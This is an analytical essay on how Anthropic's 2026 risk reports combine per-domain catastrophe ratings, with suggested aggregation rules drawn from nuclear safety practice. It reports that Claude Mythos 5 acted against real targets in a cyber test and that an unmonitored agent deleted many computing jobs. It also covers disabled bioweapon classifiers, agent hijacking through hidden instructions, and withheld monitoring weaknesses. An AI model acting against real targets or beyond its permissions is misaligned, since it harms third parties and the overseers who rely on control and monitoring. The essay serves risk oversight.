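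Anthropic gives no rating for the total. "Low for each" describes the profile, and it matches what the worst-domain rule would give. But benefits have to outweigh all the risks together. To get from the profile to that conclusion, Anthropic needs four premises:

- The risk in each domain is low.
- The list includes every domain that matters.
- The low risks don't add up to a substantial one.
- The risks don't make one another much worse.

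### Testing the premises

Anthropic later said that one of the four ratings was too low. The company uses classifiers to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these were off for all traffic from the outside contractors who give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this access. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the log of flagged messages, so nobody noticed. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from known weapons to low. It had written in the February report that it expected classifier outages that let harmful queries through to be rare, but the classifiers had already been off for the contractors' traffic for about nine months.

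The gap probably did little harm. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the old transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing, and staff who read those 62 found no clear misuse. But The Next Web quotes Anthropic's conclusion that similar unknown problems are now more likely, which is a reason to doubt the other ratings too. The statement that risks were "low for each" is still true after the correction, mostly because it was so broad.

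The list of domains is harder to defend as complete because it leaves out cyber attack. Anthropic argues that concentrating on a few risks produces better safeguards and analysis than covering many. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to think AI will change that. It also implies that AI could help defenders more than attackers in cyber, but it finds this hard to imagine for biological weapons.

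These are good reasons for deciding where to put safety staff, but weaker ones for leaving a risk out of a total, because a risk too small to be a priority still adds to it. thezvi understands the argument that cyber isn't catastrophic enough on its own, but finds it odd to exclude it "even now" and thinks the company has to deal with it in practice. Anthropic does include cyber in another document, a framework of obligations for developers, where the priority categories are biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research.

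How much it matters to leave out cyber depends on the rule used to combine the risks. If the invented developer dropped cyber from its list, its highest rating would fall from 4 to 3, and its chance of at least one direct catastrophe in a year would fall from 5.3% to about 0.1%, but its expected harm would fall by less than 1%. Leaving cyber out could therefore be defended only by someone who cares about expected deaths and not about how often catastrophes happen.

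Anthropic doesn't discuss whether its low risks add up, and it doesn't define its ratings numerically. If "low" meant a chance below 1% a year and "very low" a chance below 0.1%, the February ratings would allow a total of up to 1.3% a year, mostly from novel weapons. After the correction to the rating for known weapons, they would allow up to 2.2%. The true total could be far below either figure, but the ratings don't show that.

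The last premise conflicts with Anthropic's own description of sabotage and automated research, which the company fears mainly because they could amplify other risks. The verdict can still be right if both are unlikely enough, so it depends heavily on the ratings for those two threats.

Acceleration also amplifies risk, but it is not on the list. Anthropic assesses each threat in two ways: the risk its systems add to the risk from everyone else's, and the risk if all developers had models and practices like its own. Neither covers the case the caveat describes, in which a rival copies Anthropic's advances but has weaker safeguards.

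The cost-benefit step also requires some idea of the benefits. Anthropic describes them, including discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and safety methods that other developers can copy, but doesn't estimate their size. It expects this part of the argument to matter more if risks rise. Since neither the risks nor the benefits are measured, the test amounts to a claim that the risks are so small that almost any benefit outweighs them. That may have been true in February, but it depends on the combined risk being low, and Anthropic had only shown that the individual risks were low.

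Anthropic weighed the risk of novel weapons against the benefits of biology research. Blocking every use of its models that might help with such weapons would also block useful research, and Anthropic was unsure whether any way of reducing the risk to "very low" would do society more good than harm.

### The August 2026 verdict

The August report covers events up to July 15. The blog post ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes ratings that are now all "low":

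| Threat model | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, now called misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known weapons | Very low but not negligible, later corrected to low | Low |
| Novel weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

With the same illustrative numbers, four low ratings allow a total risk of up to 4%, about three times the original ceiling. A reader who saw only "low for each" in both reports would miss the difference.

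The misalignment rating rose because of incidents in cyber tests, mainly the UK AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real targets. ai.rud.is dates those runs to July 25–28, after the period the report covers. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published the report. It had still assessed overall alignment risk as very low when it released Claude Opus 5, only weeks before the report.

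Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain, though it said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web. In a later assessment of incidents in cyber tests, Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned but narrow in scope, since the models kept trying to solve the exercise throughout.

It may seem inconsistent to believe the argument and reject its conclusion, but it needn't be. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% if the argument is sound and 2% if it isn't, and there is a 5% chance that it isn't. The overall chance is then

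0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.11%

Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so surprising incidents can raise the rating a lot even if every step still looks sound. The same reasoning applies to the other domains, where Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in its safeguards and had tests that no longer detected improvements.

thezvi strongly disagrees that the arguments supported "very low" and would be inclined to call the risk "medium". One of the objections needs no new evidence. Anthropic separately rates the risk of engineered misalignment, which somebody causes on purpose, as low. The whole can't be safer than one of its parts, so misalignment as a whole was at least "low" already.

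Cyber still had no chapter or rating, although ai.rud.is calls it the biggest driver of change in the report. An incident in which a model attacks real people on its own initiative can raise the misalignment rating, but the same attack directed by a criminal affects no rating. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again kept cyber separate from the catastrophic risk ratings. Its cyber chapter described the strongest capabilities of any model Anthropic had released. The card kept misalignment at "low rather than very low", citing the same incidents.

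Changes in scope make the two reports harder to compare. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause of sabotage. By thezvi's account, the August version excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, so the rating rose even though the category became narrower. In one incident, an AI agent running without permission checks or monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs, and Anthropic believes it meant to delete only its own. If so, the deletion was a mistake and presumably falls outside the new definition.

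Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons, from models that can "significantly help" attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that the company thinks its models may already give significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

It is unclear whether the risk rating for automated research changed. In February, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in its summary table but called it "low for the time being" in the body of the report. In September, it wrote that it "continue[s]" to assess the risk as low. ai.rud.is counts this rating as unchanged.

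### A rating with inadequate support

The two February ratings that matter most for amplification were not equally well supported. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, examined the "very low" rating for automated research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for this rating because its autonomy tests were mostly no longer informative. The crucial question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

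The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result could not establish that the chance was very low. Five people at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that such conversations could push people towards reassuring answers, though it saw no sign of strong pressure. METR (2026) also objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

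METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Even if AI can't fully automate research, it could run all the experiments while people choose the direction, and that might speed up progress enough to be dangerous.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating an important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic didn't have that record of public use when it published the rating in February, and no developer can have one for a model that it uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

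The developer can work out how much the overall verdict would change if such a rating were wrong. It shouldn't simply accept the rating, and leaving the domain out would count its risk as zero. Suppose the invented developer's only evidence on autonomy were a survey like Anthropic's, which put the chance of the autonomy event below 50%. Because the event triples the other risks, expected harm would be between 11,100 and 22,200 deaths a year. That range is wide, but a tenfold error in the misalignment estimate would matter more. Under the worst-domain rule, the overall rating would be 4 or 5, since cyber already sets a minimum of 4. A board that would make the same decision anywhere in those ranges can go ahead without better evidence on autonomy.

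The developer should also be less confident in the overall verdict than in any single rating, because "low for each" is a claim about all the domains at once. If it is 95% sure of three ratings and 70% sure of the fourth, it can be at most 70% sure that all four are right, and should be only about 60% sure if its possible errors are independent. Anthropic expressed no such reduction in confidence in February.

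### How nuclear engineers add unequal risks

Nuclear engineers have long had to add risks known with unequal precision. They estimate how often an accident would damage a reactor's core, with separate figures for equipment failures, fires, floods and earthquakes. Adding these figures makes sense, unlike adding domain ratings, because they all have the same unit, accidents per year of operation. But the evidence ranges from decades of records on pumps and valves to estimates for the rarest earthquakes, which go far beyond anything in the records. Analysts also make pessimistic assumptions in some studies, often those on fires, to save effort.

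In their guidance on this problem, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, all advise looking at what makes up the total, and how realistic each part is, before comparing the total with a limit.

A sum of risk estimates is wrong when some of them are deliberately pessimistic. Uncertainty alone doesn't cause this, because averages add up correctly however uncertain they are. For example, a nuclear plant might have estimates of 10 core-damaging accidents per million years from equipment failures, 20 from earthquakes and a pessimistic 50 from fires, for a total of 80. Poor maintenance then doubles the equipment figure to 20, while a more careful study cuts the fire figure to 15. The total falls to 55, so the plant looks safer although it has become more dangerous.

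Anthropic's profile may have the same problem. Anthropic rated misalignment low out of caution but presumably meant some of its other ratings as best estimates. If it later drops the caution, readers could mistake the lower rating for a real fall in risk. Anthropic could avoid this by publishing its best estimate next to the cautious rating.

### Alternatives to a single judgment

The simplest alternative is to publish the profile without combining the ratings. Each rating would come with the developer's confidence in it, the main evidence and the date. A reader could see that one "low" reflects extensive testing and another reflects doubt about the tests. An uncombined profile can also show whether risk has risen. In August no Anthropic rating was better than in February and misalignment was worse, even after the correction for known weapons. Risk had therefore risen by dominance, which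 doesn't require weighing one domain against another, provided the narrower definitions don't make the two months' ratings incomparable. But a profile isn't enough for a cost-benefit test, and busy readers will combine the ratings themselves by unstated rules.

A developer that needs a total can set a limit for each domain and add a cap on the sum. US nuclear regulators use a similar structure for changes to a plant. They normally won't consider a change that adds more than 10 core-damaging accidents per million years. If a change adds between 1 and 10, they want the plant's total to be below 100.

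For the invented developer, suppose the yearly limits are 0.2% for biology, 6% for cyber, 3% for autonomy and 0.0015% for misalignment, and the cap is 17,500 expected deaths. The current total of 11,544 is under the cap. If misalignment alone rose to its limit, the total would be 16,744, still under the cap. If biology reached its limit too, the total would be 17,784, and the developer would have to reduce at least one risk even though every domain was within its limit. Under this arrangement, a lower risk in one domain can still offset a higher risk in another, but only while the higher risk stays within its own limit.

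The cap has the weaknesses of any expected-harm total, including its reliance on the exchange rate and on a guess about misalignment. The separate limits don't depend on the exchange rate, so they would still give some protection if the total turned out to be meaningless.

A company that rates risk only in words can cap the number of domains at each level. For example, it could require that no domain be rated above "low" and that at most two be rated "low". Anthropic's February profile would pass this test, even after correction, and its August profile would fail. The company would have to ensure that "low" means about the same thing in every domain.

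Another option is to accept a conclusion only if several rules support it. Suppose a new plan halves the invented developer's misalignment risk, lowering that rating from 2 to 1. The plan also raises the chance of the biological event from 0.1% to 0.12%, but leaves its rating at 3. The highest rating stays at 4 and the 1-in-200 loss stays at $20 billion. The equal-weight average falls from 2.75 to 2.5, and expected harm falls from 11,544 to 6,552 deaths. The new plan is no riskier under any of these rules, so the board can adopt it without deciding which rule is best. Dominance can't settle this comparison because the biological risk rises.

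The rules give different verdicts on the earlier plan that cut cyber risk and dropped biological safeguards, because it lowered the equal-weight average but raised the worst rating from 4 to 5. The board would then have to debate the trade-off directly.

The developer should choose its set of rules before seeing the results, since a verdict will nearly always fail at least one rule if the list is long enough. It should also prefer rules that use different information. Expected harm and expected shortfall both get about 90% of their total from the same misalignment estimate, so their agreement adds little support for a verdict. Anthropic's overall verdict of "low" in February passes the worst-domain rule and any average of the four ratings, but nobody can test it against expected harm without numerical estimates.

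### What judgment can use, and what outsiders can't check

Judgment can use evidence that doesn't fit into a formula. For example, Anthropic considered whether an attacker could hijack one of its AI agents, by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, and make it work on biological weapons. ai.rud.is highlights an economic argument that this is extremely unlikely. Anyone who could reliably hijack agents could already use them to get free computing for ordinary work, which would be easier and more profitable, and nobody seems to have done so on a large scale. This absence is evidence, even though it isn't a test score or an incident count. METR reasoned similarly when it gave weight to the lack of reports about Opus 4.6.

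Using judgment can also let a company change its rating quickly. Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating within weeks of the July incidents, although its written argument didn't require the change. A company following a fixed formula might have had to publish a rating of "very low" that it privately doubted.

A formula could use all of this evidence, but somebody would first have to judge what probabilities to assign. Critics could then change one probability and recalculate the result, whereas with a verdict reached without a formula, they can only propose a different verdict.

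In the August disagreement, Anthropic published a verdict of "low", though it thought its arguments probably supported "very low", and a reader leaned towards "medium". As thezvi points out, nobody has strictly defined these words, so without numbers it isn't clear whether Anthropic and the reader disagree about the danger or about what the words mean.

Outsiders also lack some of the evidence. Anthropic describes the main weaknesses of its internal monitoring only in an unredacted version of the report, so that future models don't learn about them from the public version. This precaution is sensible, but it means only a few people can check a rating that depends on the monitoring. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but did not.

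The company making the judgment also benefits from a verdict of low risk, because that verdict supports its case for carrying on. The August rise went against this interest, which counts in Anthropic's favor. But readers can't tell how often this interest affects the verdict in closer cases.

Developers could make such judgments easier to check without adopting a formula. They could define each rating word with a range of probabilities, keep each domain's scope fixed between reports, and state in advance what evidence would raise a rating. They could also ask several people to rate the overall risk separately before discussing it, and publish the spread. Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review its August draft, with access to internal messages and documents. According to The Next Web, readers learned from that review that senior staff had argued both for and against raising the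 misalignment rating. A count of how many of them favored each rating, with their reasons, would have given a better idea of how firm the "low" rating was.
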